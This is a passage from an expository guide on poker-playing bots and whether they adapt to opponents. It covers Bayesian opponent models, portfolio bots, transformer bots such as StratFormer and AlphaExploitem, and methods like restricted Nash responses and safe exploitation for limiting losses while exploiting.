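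News reports sometimes confused the two kinds of learning. eTeknix's *AI Wipes the Floor with Four Poker Pros* reported the researchers' denial but also said that the bot had spotted its opponents' weaknesses and changed its tactics during play to suit them, which is close to the opposite of what Sandholm had said. Even people who had played the bot could easily get this impression. GeekWire (2017) quotes Chou as saying he was most surprised by its ability to learn and improve every day.

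It is hard to say how much the repairs contributed to the win. Brown credits them with the turnaround after the first week, but that was also when the professionals tried their reraising plan, and nobody played a version of Libratus without the repairs for comparison. Before the match, Libratus had already beaten Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier bot, by 63 mbb/hand with re-solving. Its raw blueprint had lost to the same bot by 8 mbb/hand, a margin small enough to be chance, so at least against that bot, its advantage came from re-solving.

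### Bots and solvers since 2019

In their 2019 paper on Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm wrote that every competitive hold'em AI of at least the previous six years had computed its strategy with some form of CFR. Fixed balanced play was still the standard in 2026, when Murgoci and colleagues built AlphaExploitem and Caen and colleagues built StratFormer to improve on it by exploiting opponents. But a bot that adapts can also use a balanced strategy as one component, as SafeAdapt-Poker does with its frozen base strategy. So if a bot's description mentions CFR, that shows how its strategy began, but not whether the strategy changes during a match.

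Commercial solvers are programs for studying poker that compute a strategy for a situation the user enters. They don't play against anyone, so they have no opponent to adapt to. Their strategies aren't always balanced, because some solvers let the user fix how the opponent plays and then compute the best reply. A bot that copied such a reply would be exploitative, but its strategy would still be fixed.

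A bot met online may come with no description. Brown and Sandholm kept Libratus's code private because people play this form of poker for money, but they published an outline of its main algorithms. Brown told Pempus that they had no plans to run Libratus online, but that this wouldn't stop others from using its published methods in their own bots. To tell whether a commercial bot from 2025 or 2026 follows this design or keeps a separate record of each opponent's hands, one would need the maker's documentation.

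## Read the design: bots that model their opponents

A bot that models its opponents has to store information from earlier hands and use it to change how it plays. Researchers have built such bots in three main ways. Some keep an estimate of the opponent's strategy. Others keep a running score for each of several ready-made strategies. The newest are neural networks that take the earlier hands directly as input.

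### Estimating the opponent's strategy

Southey and colleagues start from a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy the opponent might be using. After every hand, their program uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of strategies that made the observed play likely and lower that of the others. Before the next hand, it computes a reply to the updated probabilities and keeps to it until the hand ends.

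In the river game, the caller's strategy is a single number, the folding rate f. A standard prior for a rate is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) gives each value of f a weight proportional to f^(a−1) × (1−f)^(b−1). Its average is a/(a+b), so a and b act like counts of past folds and calls. For Leduc hold'em, Southey and colleagues used the three-action version, with a parameter of 2 for each of folding, calling and raising. The equivalent here is Beta(2, 2), which makes 50% the most likely folding rate but still allows for a wide range of rates.

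Suppose the bettor bets ten times, and the caller folds seven times and calls three times. If the caller's folding rate is f, the probability of this record is proportional to f^7 × (1−f)^3. Multiplying by the prior, which is proportional to f × (1−f), gives f^8 × (1−f)^4, which is Beta(9, 5). The new estimate of f is 9/14, or about 64%. At that rate a bluff earns about 0.29 on average and a check earns 0, so the best response is to bluff with every worthless hand. If the estimate is right, the bettor will average 0.82 per deal instead of the 0.75 from balanced play. But Beta(9, 5) still leaves a 13% chance that the caller folds less than half the time, in which case always bluffing earns less than balanced play.

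A different prior can reverse the best response. A programmer who expects people to call too often might start from Beta(4, 12). The same ten bets then give an estimated folding rate of 11/26, or 42%, and the bettor should never bluff.

Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, measured how much the prior matters in three-player Kuhn poker. Their bot played an equilibrium strategy for 100 hands, then a best response to its estimates of both opponents. It competed with ten bots written by students and three equilibrium strategies, in matches of 3,000 hands. With a prior centred on an equilibrium, the bot finished first, winning 0.048 chips per hand compared with 0.037 for the best equilibrium strategy. When they changed only the prior, to the one with a 2 for each action, whose average is random play, the bot lost 0.054 chips per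 hand and finished second to last out of 14.

### What folded hands conceal

The caller in the river game always holds the same hand, so the bettor doesn't need to see it. A bot playing as the caller has a harder job, because it needs to know how often the person bluffs but doesn't see the person's cards when it folds to a bet.

Suppose the bot initially assigns equal probability to two kinds of bettor. One bluffs with half of its worthless hands and the other with all of them, and both always bet the unbeatable hand. The table shows how likely each observation is with each kind of bettor, and how the bot should update its probabilities.

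| What the bot sees | Bettor who bluffs half the time | Bettor who always bluffs | New probability of "always bluffs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bet, which it calls, and a worthless hand | 0.25 | 0.50 | 67% |
| A bet, which it calls, and an unbeatable hand | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A bet, to which it folds | 0.75 | 1.00 | 57% |
| A check and a worthless hand | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |

The figures for a fold are the sums of the two rows above it, because the bettor could have held either hand. Southey and colleagues use the same method in larger games. If a hand goes to a showdown, they multiply the probabilities that a strategy gives to the opponent's actions with the cards shown. If someone folds, they add up this product over every hand the opponent could have held, which is 990 hands on a hold'em river. A fold therefore gives some evidence, but weaker evidence than seeing a bluff.

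A bot that learns only from what it sees can get stuck. Southey and colleagues compared their method with Vexbot, an earlier bot that counted its opponents' actions without a prior. Vexbot could come to estimate that its opponent always shows a winning hand. It would then fold with high probability in certain situations, and each fold kept it from seeing evidence that could have corrected the estimate. A person who met the bot at this stage might take it for a fixed, overcautious program, although it had become overcautious by learning from earlier hands.

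### Explicit models in full-size hold'em

Southey and colleagues first tested their method on Leduc hold'em. At the start of each 200-hand trial, the program drew 1,000 strategies at random from the prior and then updated their probabilities after every hand. They compared three ways of replying:

- a best response to all the strategies at once, weighted by probability
- a best response to the single most probable strategy
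- a best response to one strategy drawn at random according to the probabilities, which keeps the bot trying different things

The choice made little difference against opponents with fixed strategies, because within 20 hands one of the 1,000 strategies had nearly all the probability. All three earned more than Vexbot against opponents drawn from the same prior. Southey and colleagues point out that this test is the best possible case for a Bayesian method, since every opponent fits its assumptions.

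A Texas hold'em player almost never meets the same situation twice in 200 hands, so separate estimates of the opponent's play in each situation are useless. Southey and colleagues asked a poker expert for a prior that describes a whole strategy with ten numbers, such as how often the player bluffs relative to the balanced frequency. One observed bluff then changes the estimates for many situations. Over 280 trials, the resulting bot did about as well as Vexbot, with a small advantage late in the 200 hands. The opponents again came from the prior, so the trials don't show how the method would do against people. The method also assumes that the opponent's strategy never changes, which Southey and colleagues call unrealistic.

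Bard has similar doubts about other early work. Tests of Vexbot and its successor BRPlayer generally ran for at least 40,000 hands, more than a person would normally play against one opponent, and many of the good results came against very weak programs. Ganzfried and Sandholm's 2011 method counts only public actions, which avoids the problem of hidden cards, and then looks for the strategy closest to balanced play that fits the counts. According to Ganzfried and colleagues, the method beat a near-equilibrium strategy against several of the weakest programs in a limit hold'em competition, but nobody tested it against medium or strong ones.

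### Choosing among prepared strategies

A portfolio bot's programmers prepare several strategies before the match, and the bot estimates only how much each would earn against the current opponent, not the opponent's strategy itself. With four strategies, it has four numbers to estimate, however large the game is. Preparing the strategies in advance also leaves time for the slower computations that robust counter-strategies need. Polaris, which beat professionals in 2008, was a portfolio bot.

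The bot still has to decide which strategy to use while its estimates are poor. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, where each play both earns money and provides information. The UCB1 algorithm adds an allowance to each strategy's average winnings so far and always picks the strategy with the highest total. The allowance shrinks the more the bot uses a strategy, so little-used strategies get another chance now and then. Bard warns that UCB1 assumes the payouts don't change over time, which is risky against an opponent who adapts.

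Exp3G belongs to a family of algorithms that don't make this assumption. For each strategy, it keeps an estimate, G, of the total that strategy would have won so far, and gives the strategy a probability proportional to e^(ηG). The number η sets how strongly the bot favors strategies with higher totals.

Suppose a bot betting in the river game has two strategies, "always bluff" and "never bluff", with η = 0.1 and accurate totals. Against an opponent who never calls, "always bluff" earns 1.0 per deal and "never bluff" earns 0.5. After 20 deals "always bluff" leads by 10, so the bot plays it with probability e^1/(e^1 + 1), or 73%. After 60 deals the probability is 95%. If the opponent then starts to call every bet, the lead shrinks by 0.5 per deal and takes another 60 deals to disappear. During those deals the bot earns less than a balanced bettor would. A portfolio bot can therefore be slow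 to change, and someone who switches styles to test it may give up before it reacts.

To estimate totals for strategies it isn't using, the bot can use importance sampling, the reweighting method described earlier. Bard's bots also use what he calls imaginary observations. If the river bettor bets an unbeatable hand and the caller folds, a bluff would have won the pot too, because the caller can't see the difference. The bot can therefore use one hand to help estimate what the bettor would have earned with other cards. This method can introduce a small error in hold'em, where the opponent's unseen cards affect which other hands were possible, but it removes much of the luck from the estimates.

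### Bard's limit hold'em study

Bard built his portfolios from the logs of the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, a contest between poker programs. They covered 13 bots, with at least 8.4 million hands for each, and showed every private card. He used a method called data biased response to compute a counter-strategy to each bot from its hands. The method limits the loss if the model of the opponent is wrong. It also produces an imitation of each bot, which he used as a practice opponent.

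A large portfolio takes longer to explore, so Bard also made a smaller one of four strategies. He added them one at a time, each time choosing the one that would most increase the portfolio's winnings against the imitations if the bot always played its best strategy against each. During a match, Exp3G played a weighted mixture of all the strategies instead of switching between them, and gave each a weight of at least 2%. The bot therefore had some chance of taking every action that its strategies could take, which importance sampling requires.

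Each match lasted 3,000 hands. The table shows the average winnings in mbb/hand.

| Bot | Against the 4 imitations the small portfolio was built for | Against all 13 imitations | Against the real 2011 competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced strategy | 369 | 174 | Not tested |
| One fixed counter-strategy to the pooled hands of the 4 bots | 683 | 275 | Not tested |
| 4 strategies, chosen by UCB1 | 680 | 275 | Not tested |
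| 13 strategies, mixed by Exp3G | 660 | 290 | 290 |
| 4 strategies, mixed by Exp3G | 733 | 293 | 317 |

The small portfolio won far more than the balanced strategy, but most of its advantage came from preparation before the match. Against all 13 imitations, the fixed counter-strategy earned 101 mbb/hand more than balanced play, and adapting during the match added only about 18 mbb/hand.

The last column comes from a server that let researchers play against the programs from the 2011 competition. The University of Alberta's original entry had averaged 224 mbb/hand and finished third in the event for total winnings. Bard replaced it with his portfolio bots and recalculated the standings. The small portfolio won with 317, against 277 for the runner-up, Calamari. The large one also came out ahead, by 290 to 275, but that margin could be due to chance. None of the counter-strategies used data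 from 2011, but the field was not entirely new, since at least four bot names, such as Sartre and Slumbot, appear in both years. The study didn't run the fixed counter-strategy against the 2011 programs, so it doesn't show how much of the portfolios' success came from adapting.

Calamari itself was a fixed neural network that its author, Marv Andersen, had trained to imitate earlier winners. His later entries, built the same way, won the 2013 and 2014 limit events ahead of Bard's adaptive bots.

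### The portfolio bots in competition

Bard's bots also entered the real competitions from 2012 to 2014, including the no-limit events. Each year the university entered a mostly balanced bot in a separate event, so the two can be compared. In the no-limit games, the organisers capped the winnings counted from any one opponent at 750 mbb/hand, so that a single very weak program couldn't decide the result. The table gives each bot's average in mbb/hand against the opponents that both faced.

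| No-limit competition | Portfolio bot, all winnings | Balanced bot, all winnings | Portfolio bot, with the cap | Balanced bot, with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,474 | 472 | 297 | 268 |
| 2014 | 1,029 | 519 | 182 | 328 |

The portfolio bot's lead came mainly from a few very weak programs. In 2013 it won 8,927 mbb/hand from one and 5,709 from another, but lost between 105 and 184 to each of five stronger programs. The balanced bot beat or tied all five. Without the cap, the portfolio bot would have won the event in both years.

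In the 2013 competition, the bot's portfolio contained only a balanced strategy and one counter-strategy built from the pooled hands of earlier competitors. The competition didn't record which strategies the bot was using, so Bard can't say how much each contributed to the result. In separate tests, the counter-strategy alone lost more than 500 mbb/hand to several near-equilibrium programs, while the complete bot lost less than 200 mbb/hand to the strong programs in the competition. Bard takes this as a sign that the bot moved towards its balanced strategy against them, although simply mixing the two strategies could account for some of the difference.

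In 2012, the portfolio had very little to exploit in limit hold'em. Most of the programs were close to balanced, the winner averaged only 29 mbb/hand, and Bard's bot finished fourth with 7. An adaptive bot that plays only strong opponents may look just like a fixed one.

*On the Construction, Maintenance and Analysis of Case-Based Strategies in Computer Poker* (Rubin, 2013) describes another family of bots, which choose actions by looking up similar situations in the recorded hands of strong players. The basic versions don't change during play. One extension switches between the records of different experts, as a portfolio does, and another classifies the opponent's type and adjusts to it. Rubin tested the basic bots against people and plotted the portfolio version's results from play against four other programs.

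### Neural networks that read past hands

StratFormer and AlphaExploitem, both from 2026, are each a single network that adapts to an opponent's earlier play. Neither needs an explicit prior or a set of separate strategies. Both use a transformer, a type of neural network that can give different weight to different items in a long sequence.

Caen and colleagues give StratFormer a description of each decision either player has made in the match so far. It includes the visible cards, the pot and 15 running statistics that track how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in five kinds of situation. One part of the network predicts the opponent's next action and another chooses StratFormer's action.

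Training has two phases. In the first, the program mostly plays a balanced strategy while the network learns to predict its opponents. In the second, it learns to copy a blend of balanced play and the best response to each opponent. The weight on balanced play is 0.35 × (1 − ε/0.40), where ε is the opponent's exploitability, and zero when ε is 0.40 or more. For an opponent with an exploitability of 0.20, the training target is 17.5% balanced play and 82.5% best response.

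The 50 training opponents were distorted versions of the balanced strategy, each pushed towards a habit such as calling or raising too much. For the test, Caen and colleagues made 12 new opponents the same way, using six styles at two strengths each. StratFormer played 3,000 hands of Leduc hold'em against each new opponent, three times, and a balanced strategy played the same deals.

StratFormer earned an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the balanced strategy. But it gained 0.821 against one opponent, an extreme "maniac" who raised far too often, and an average of only 0.041 against the other 11. Judging by Caen and colleagues' margins of error, StratFormer did clearly better than balanced play against seven of the 12 opponents and clearly worse against two. Its worst result was against a mild over-caller, where it earned 0.171 less than balanced play. Caen and colleagues suspect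 that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folded, which would be the same mistake as bluffing in the river game against a caller who calls more than half the time. It also earned 0.050 less than the balanced strategy against a balanced opponent.

These results compare StratFormer with a different strategy rather than with a version of StratFormer that lacks the record of play. A fixed strategy suited to aggressive opponents might have produced part of the gain, so the average doesn't show how much came from adapting.

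Murgoci and colleagues did make that comparison with AlphaExploitem. They extended AlphaHoldem, an earlier hold'em bot that learned by playing against its own past versions, by adding a component that processes every action and every revealed card from earlier hands. It summarizes each hand, then compares the summaries. Separate parts of the network handle the current hand, so the researchers could hide the earlier hands without changing anything else.

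AlphaExploitem trained against strong past versions of itself, a wider selection of its older versions, and weak strategies written by hand (seven for Kuhn poker and eight for Leduc hold'em), such as one that nearly always folds. Murgoci and colleagues then tested it against these weak strategies and others it had not trained against. The table shows its average winnings in big blinds per hand, alongside those of an equilibrium strategy.

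| Game and opponents | Equilibrium strategy | AlphaExploitem with earlier hands hidden | AlphaExploitem with earlier hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, opponents from training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Kuhn, new opponents | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Leduc, opponents from training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Leduc, new opponents | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 |

In Leduc hold'em, hiding the earlier hands from AlphaExploitem cut its winnings by about half, which is direct evidence that it adapts. AlphaHoldem's original design, which never sees earlier hands, won about 0.5 from the Leduc training opponents, so AlphaExploitem was not unusually weak without them, as it might have been if it were merely used to having them. Its gains were also spread widely across opponents, unlike StratFormer's. Against an equilibrium strategy in Leduc, AlphaExploitem lost slightly.

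Both teams tested their bots only against opponents simpler than people. All of StratFormer's test opponents kept to one strategy. AlphaExploitem's did too, except for one in Kuhn poker that switched every 50 hands between raising wildly and always folding.

### How far this is from hold'em

Kuhn poker has 12 situations in which a player must make a decision. Leduc hold'em has 288, or 936 if cards of different suits are treated as distinct, as Caen and colleagues do. Limit hold'em has about a trillion times as many as Leduc, and no-limit hold'em has far more.

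StratFormer learns by copying exact best responses, which are feasible to compute for Leduc but not for Texas hold'em. Caen and colleagues expect that a larger version would need approximate best responses. AlphaExploitem doesn't need best responses to train, but Murgoci and colleagues say that writing a good set of weak opponents may be harder in a larger game. Its memory is also limited, so in a long match it would lose information about the oldest hands.

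Recent work on large games addresses parts of the problem. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) is about computing counter-strategies in games too large to solve completely, but it assumes that a model of the opponent already exists. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) proposes a no-limit hold'em bot that would learn balanced play by playing against itself, track its opponents' tendencies and shift its strategy during play. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had language models play full no-limit hold'em with a record of earlier hands, but only against one another.

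*Playing the Player* (2025) describes Patrick, a bot designed to exploit human mistakes rather than to play a balanced strategy. Patrick played 64,267 hands of online hold'em against 7,159 people, with blinds of 1 and 2 cents. The games were "fast-fold", a format that moves players to a new table as soon as they fold.

Patrick had little chance to learn about individuals. It played about nine hands for every person it met. Even if each hand had involved five opponents, it would have shared an average of only 45 hands with each, and many of those would have ended before the flop. In the river game, the reply still had a 13% chance of being wrong after ten observed bets, and 45 hands of hold'em would rarely include ten decisions of the same kind. Patrick's results are therefore better evidence of how well a strategy aimed at low-stakes players in general works than of whether a bot can adapt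 to one person.

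## Weigh what adapting gains against what it risks

Pluribus could have adapted in principle. Brown and Sandholm describe how a bot might start with equilibrium play and gradually shift to exploiting the weaknesses it has seen. They kept Pluribus fixed because adapting could let opponents exploit it in return and because learning takes many hands. Researchers have found several ways to limit the losses from being exploited, some of them before Pluribus, but the number of hands needed remains the harder problem.

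### What a wrong model costs

Johanson (2007), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, measured how badly a best response can do against the wrong opponent. He recorded about a million hands from each of seven heads-up limit hold'em programs, with all the cards visible. He counted how often each program folded, called and raised in groups of similar situations, then computed a best response to each program's frequencies.

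The best responses beat their targets, sometimes by huge margins. One won 2,170 mbb/hand from Attack60, a failed attempt at an exploitative bot, while a balanced bot called CFR5 won only 93 from it. But the same best response lost to all seven other programs tested, including CFR5, by 305 to 701 mbb/hand. Even Attack60 beat every best response designed for another program.

The river game shows why best responses are fragile. If a caller folds 51% of the time, the best response is to bluff with every worthless hand. This earns only 0.005 per deal more than balanced play, but loses 0.25 per deal if the caller starts calling every bet. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found the same pattern in Leduc hold'em, where the most exploitable of the best responses they compared was the one aimed at the opponent with the mildest errors. Caen and colleagues, whose StratFormer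 learns partly by copying best responses, acknowledge that a best response can be highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong.

### Hedging with a restricted Nash response

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposes a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The method solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can play freely otherwise. A hidden random draw at the start of each hand decides which, so the bot needs one strategy that works for both cases. With p = 0 the result is ordinary equilibrium play, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

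Suppose the bettor in the river game models the caller as someone who always folds. The table shows the solution for different values of p and what the bettor would then earn against two real callers.

| p | How often the free caller calls | Overall calling rate | Worthless hands the bettor bluffs with | Average against someone who always folds | Average against someone who always calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
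| 0 | 50% | 50% | Half | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 50% | Half | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 50% | Anything from half to all | 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.75 to 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 25% | All | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | No free caller | 0% | All | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A bluff makes money only if the overall calling rate is below 50%. When p is below 1/2, the free caller can make up for the model's folds by calling more often. At p = 0.25, for example, the caller is free three-quarters of the time, and calling two-thirds of those bets brings the overall rate to 50%. If the bettor bluffed more than half the time, the free caller would call every bet, so the bettor keeps the balanced rate. When p is above 1/2, the overall rate stays below 50% even if the free caller calls every bet, so the bettor always bluffs.

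Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted Nash response wins at least as much from the model as any other strategy that is no more exploitable. If another strategy won more from the model without being more exploitable, it would do better in the modified game when the opponent had to follow the model, and no worse on average when the opponent was free. The restricted Nash response would then not be the best strategy in the modified game, which contradicts its definition.

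In the river game, the bettor risks as much as it can gain. Bluffing with 60% of worthless hands earns 0.05 more per deal against someone who always folds and 0.05 less against someone who always calls. In larger games, a bot can do better by choosing deviations that earn a lot and expose it only a little. Against one Leduc opponent who called far too often, Li and Huang's restricted response with p = 0.5 gained 46% as much as the best response and was only 6% as exploitable.

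A simpler but much riskier compromise is to flip a coin before each hand and play either the balanced strategy or the best response. Against 24 Leduc opponents, Li and Huang's coin-flipping bot gained 0.227 chips per hand over balanced play, and a restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 gained 0.193. But the most exploitable strategy that the coin-flipping bot used could lose 2.04 chips per hand, compared with 0.14 for the restricted response.

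Johanson also tested restricted Nash responses in full limit hold'em. He chose p for each response so that it could be exploited for at most about 100 mbb/hand in the simplified game used to compute it. The table shows the results in mbb/hand for four of the seven targets.

| Target program | Balanced bot's win from the target | Best response: win from the target | Best response: worst result against the others | Restricted Nash response: win from the target | Restricted Nash response: worst result against the others |
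|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 |
| Attack60 | 93 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 |
| Attack80 | 41 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 |
| Smallbot1239 | 70 | 106 | −89 | 111 | −20 |

The restricted responses gave up most of the possible profit from the two Attack programs, but still won at least six times as much from them as the balanced bot did. The differences of a few mbb/hand in the last row don't matter, because Johanson computed both kinds of response from the same imperfect model of each program.

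### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response limits losses but does not rule them out. Ganzfried and Sandholm developed algorithms for safe exploitation, which guarantees that a player will earn at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. Safe exploitation is possible only if the opponent makes a "gift". Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that an opponent's strategy is a gift if the bot has an equilibrium strategy to which the opponent's strategy is not a best response.

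A bot can use gifts by tracking how much they have earned it on average, beyond the value of the game. Before each hand, it considers only strategies whose exploitability is no greater than that amount, and plays the one that wins most against its model of the opponent. If the opponent suddenly changes strategy, the bot can lose only what the opponent has already given away. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) describes this as a best response with a safety limit that changes during the match.

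In the river game, the bettor's only equilibrium strategy is the balanced one. Every calling rate concedes 0.75 per deal against it and is therefore a best response, so folding too often is not a gift and the bettor's account stays at zero. Safe exploitation is impossible here, because any other bluffing rate could earn less than 0.75. To stay safe, the bettor has to keep bluffing half the time even after a thousand folds in a row, which gives up 0.25 per deal.

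A bot in the caller's seat can receive gifts, as when a person checks an unbeatable hand against a balanced caller and gives away 0.5. The bot may estimate that this person rarely bluffs, which would favor folding to every bet. If the estimate is wrong and the person always bluffs, they will win 1.00 per deal instead of 0.75, an extra loss of 0.25 for the bot. The gift therefore covers two deals of folding to every bet.

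A bot that exploits opponents safely may never react to someone whose only mistake is folding too often, yet change its play against someone who checks very strong hands. Testing it against only the first mistake would make it look as if it doesn't adapt.

Jeary and Turrini note that safe exploitation has worked in small games, where the equilibrium is usually known in advance, but that the methods for computing one don't scale to no-limit hold'em. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a less demanding standard called adaptation safety, which requires that exploiting an opponent not make the bot more exploitable than it would be otherwise. A bot with an imperfect blueprint could meet this standard, but the blueprint itself can still lose money.

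The risk of being exploited in return is also a weaker argument against adapting at a six-player table, where Pluribus played, because balanced play there lacks the guarantee it has in a two-player game. Ganzfried proposes extending restricted Nash responses to more players by assuming that each opponent follows a model with some probability and otherwise plays to win. He shows that solving his general version of the problem exactly is as hard as finding an equilibrium.

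### Setting a budget for losses

Li and Huang's bot accepts a small possible loss, up to a limit the user sets. In Leduc hold'em, the bot counts how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in 12 kinds of situation. At set points in the match, it looks for frequencies that differ from balanced play by more than 10 percentage points, allowing for chance. It models only these differences and assumes the smallest error that fits the evidence.

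From this model the bot computes restricted responses, gradually raising p. Before using one, it calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win from that strategy, and rejects the strategy if the figure is over the budget. The calculation doesn't depend on the model. A wrong model can therefore cost the bot winnings but can't push its average loss above the limit, which was 0.15 chips per hand in the main experiment. (Each player puts in one chip before the cards are dealt.)

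To test the limit, Li and Huang used an opponent that first played badly and then, once the bot had begun to exploit it, switched to the best response to the bot's strategy. The bot lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 without a budget. Against an opponent that played a best response from the start, the bot's average loss on any hand was at most 0.063 chips, while the version without a budget lost 1.79 per hand.

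At least in Leduc, this addresses Brown and Sandholm's concern that an exploiting bot can be exploited once its opponent changes. The exact check takes about three milliseconds in Leduc, but it has to go through the whole game, and Li and Huang limit their method to games small enough to solve. A hold'em bot would need an approximate check, which would not give the same guarantee.

### How many hands learning takes

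In the river game, the balanced bettor loses nothing by waiting for evidence, but small mistakes still take a long time to find. If the bettor requires a difference of two standard errors, it takes about 16 responses to a bet to tell a caller who folds 75% of the time from a balanced one, about 100 for a caller who folds 60%, and about 400 for one who folds 55%. Always bluffing earns an extra 0.125, 0.05 and 0.025 per deal against these three callers. Halving the size of the error quadruples the number of responses needed to find it and halves the gain from exploiting it.

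Learning from wins and losses is slower still. Johanson gives the standard deviation of one hand of limit hold'em as about 6,000 mbb. After 1,000 hands, a measured win rate has a standard error of about 190 mbb/hand, more than the balanced bot's advantage over any of the seven programs. His bots instead used a score that removes much of the luck from the results, although it can favor some strategies unfairly.

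Li and Huang's bot missed much of the possible gain from adapting because it waited for firm evidence. Towards the end of 800-hand matches, it earned an average of 0.209 chips per hand more than balanced play, while a best response to the opponent's true strategy would have earned 1.169 more. It made a clear profit against 13 of the 24 opponents. Twelve of the 24 made small errors in many situations rather than one or two obvious blunders. Confirming that such an opponent does something 28% of the time instead of 10% takes about 1,000 observations, but 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each kind of situation. The bot exploited one of these 12 opponents within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

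A bot can miss even a large mistake if it happens in a rare situation. Li and Huang also tried a bigger version of Leduc, with 780 situations, against three opponents that made isolated but serious blunders. A best response would have won at least 1.30 chips per hand from each. The bot won nothing extra in 800 hands, because the situation where they blundered came up too rarely.

A bot that already knows what mistakes to expect can act on less evidence. AlphaExploitem, which Murgoci and colleagues trained against weak strategies, does this, but it has no calculated limit on its losses and has played only small games. Brown and Sandholm's point about the number of hands therefore still stands for large games. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) likewise calls the effectiveness of opponent modelling in games with hidden information "quite limited"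 so far.

### Trusting the model where there is evidence

Restricted Nash responses can go wrong if the model is based on too little evidence. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, tested them against an aggressive but nearly balanced limit hold'em program. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the response both more exploitable and less profitable. The model assumed that the opponent would always call in situations that had never come up, so the response was designed to exploit a habit the opponent didn't have. A million hands of self-play didn't help either, because the program never entered many of the situations the response would put it in.

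Data biased response replaces the single p with a separate p for each situation, and each p increases with n, the number of times the opponent has acted in that situation. One version uses p = n/10 up to ten observations and p = 1 after that. Another uses p = n/(n + s), where s is a constant. In a situation that has never come up, p is zero, so the bot prepares for an opponent who plays perfectly.

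With the second formula, the river bettor should always bluff only if the number of folds divided by n + s is more than one half, which is the same as adding s imaginary calls to the record. The bettor should stop bluffing only if the number of calls divided by n + s is more than one half, which is the same as adding s imaginary folds. If neither is true, the bettor keeps the balanced rate.

In the earlier example, the caller folded seven times and called three times. One programmer's prior led to always bluffing and another's to never bluffing. With s = 1, the bettor divides 7 by 11, gets 64% and always bluffs. With s = 16, the weight of the second programmer's prior, dividing 7 and 3 by 26 gives 27% and 12%, so the bettor stays balanced. Johanson and Bowling prove that, in general, the formula finds the strategy that does best under the least favorable prior with a weight of up to s.

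In Johanson and Bowling's hold'em test, data biased responses worked with any amount of data, and also with hands the program had played against itself. But with only 100 or 1,000 hands, the improvement over balanced play was very small. The method keeps a bot from acting on poor evidence, but it doesn't make the bot learn faster. The test data also included both players' cards in every hand, which a bot doesn't see in a real match.

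### Johanson's two teams

A bot can need fewer hands to adapt if it chooses among strategies that its programmers prepared in advance. To test whether these should be pure best responses or robust ones, Johanson built two teams of four strategies, one of best responses and the other of restricted Nash responses. Both teams targeted PsOpti4, Smallbot1399, Smallbot2298 and Attack80. During a match, the UCB1 algorithm chose which of the team's strategies to use.

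Each team played 50 duplicate matches of 1,000 hands against each of the four targets. It also played two programs from the 2006 computer poker competition, BluffBot and Monash-BPP, which no member of either team targeted. The balanced bot CFR5 played the same opponents for comparison.

The team of best responses did worse than the balanced bot against three of its four targets, even though it included the right strategy for each. UCB1 had to try the other three strategies to rule them out, and each trial cost the team a lot of winnings. The team still had the highest average against the four targets, but only because it won so much from Attack80. It had the lowest winnings of the three bots against the two unfamiliar programs.

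The team of robust strategies did about as well as the balanced bot against three of the targets and much better against Attack80. It also won the most against the two unfamiliar programs. It lost little when it tried a wrong strategy, and Johanson suggests that robust strategies exploit more general weaknesses, which other programs are more likely to share. But two unfamiliar opponents are too few to tell how often this would happen. The experiment also never had a single robust strategy play every hand, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from switching.

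### Winning the most money or losing to nobody

Whether exploitation is worth the risk also depends on the bot's goal. The 2007 computer poker competition had two limit hold'em events with different scoring. In the equilibrium event, a program earned one point for each opponent it beat, however small the margin. The University of Alberta's balanced entry won this event without losing to anyone.

The online-learning event removed the weakest third of the field and ranked the rest by their total winnings against one another. Another Alberta program, Hyperborean07OL-2, lost to the next three programs in the ranking but won enough from the weaker ones to finish first. A balanced Alberta program lost to none of the others and finished second, but the gap between first and second was small enough to be chance.

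Despite the event's name, this result is not evidence that learning during a match helps. Johanson describes the winner as a "quasi-equilibrium" that was better than ordinary balanced programs at exploiting weak opponents, and doesn't mention any learning. He thought a team of robust strategies might have beaten both Alberta entries, but he didn't enter one.

Johanson and Bowling report that in 2008 the event for total winnings again went to a program that had lost to some of its opponents. In the 2007 no-limit event, SlideRule and Gomel lost several of their matches but had higher average winnings than any of the top three. The organisers ranked the field by repeatedly removing the program with the lowest total, which removed the weak opponents that had supplied most of SlideRule's and Gomel's winnings. Johanson notes that a different rule could have put either program first.

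## Test the bot with scripted opponents

Anyone who can play against a bot at will can test whether it adapts, even without documentation, by running identical copies against different opponents and comparing what the copies then do in the same situation. This doesn't measure how well the bot adapts, and Bard points out that there is no general way to measure that. Every balanced bot has the same target, an exploitability of zero, but the best play for an adaptive bot depends on its opponent, and its results against a few opponents may not hold for others.

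### The procedure

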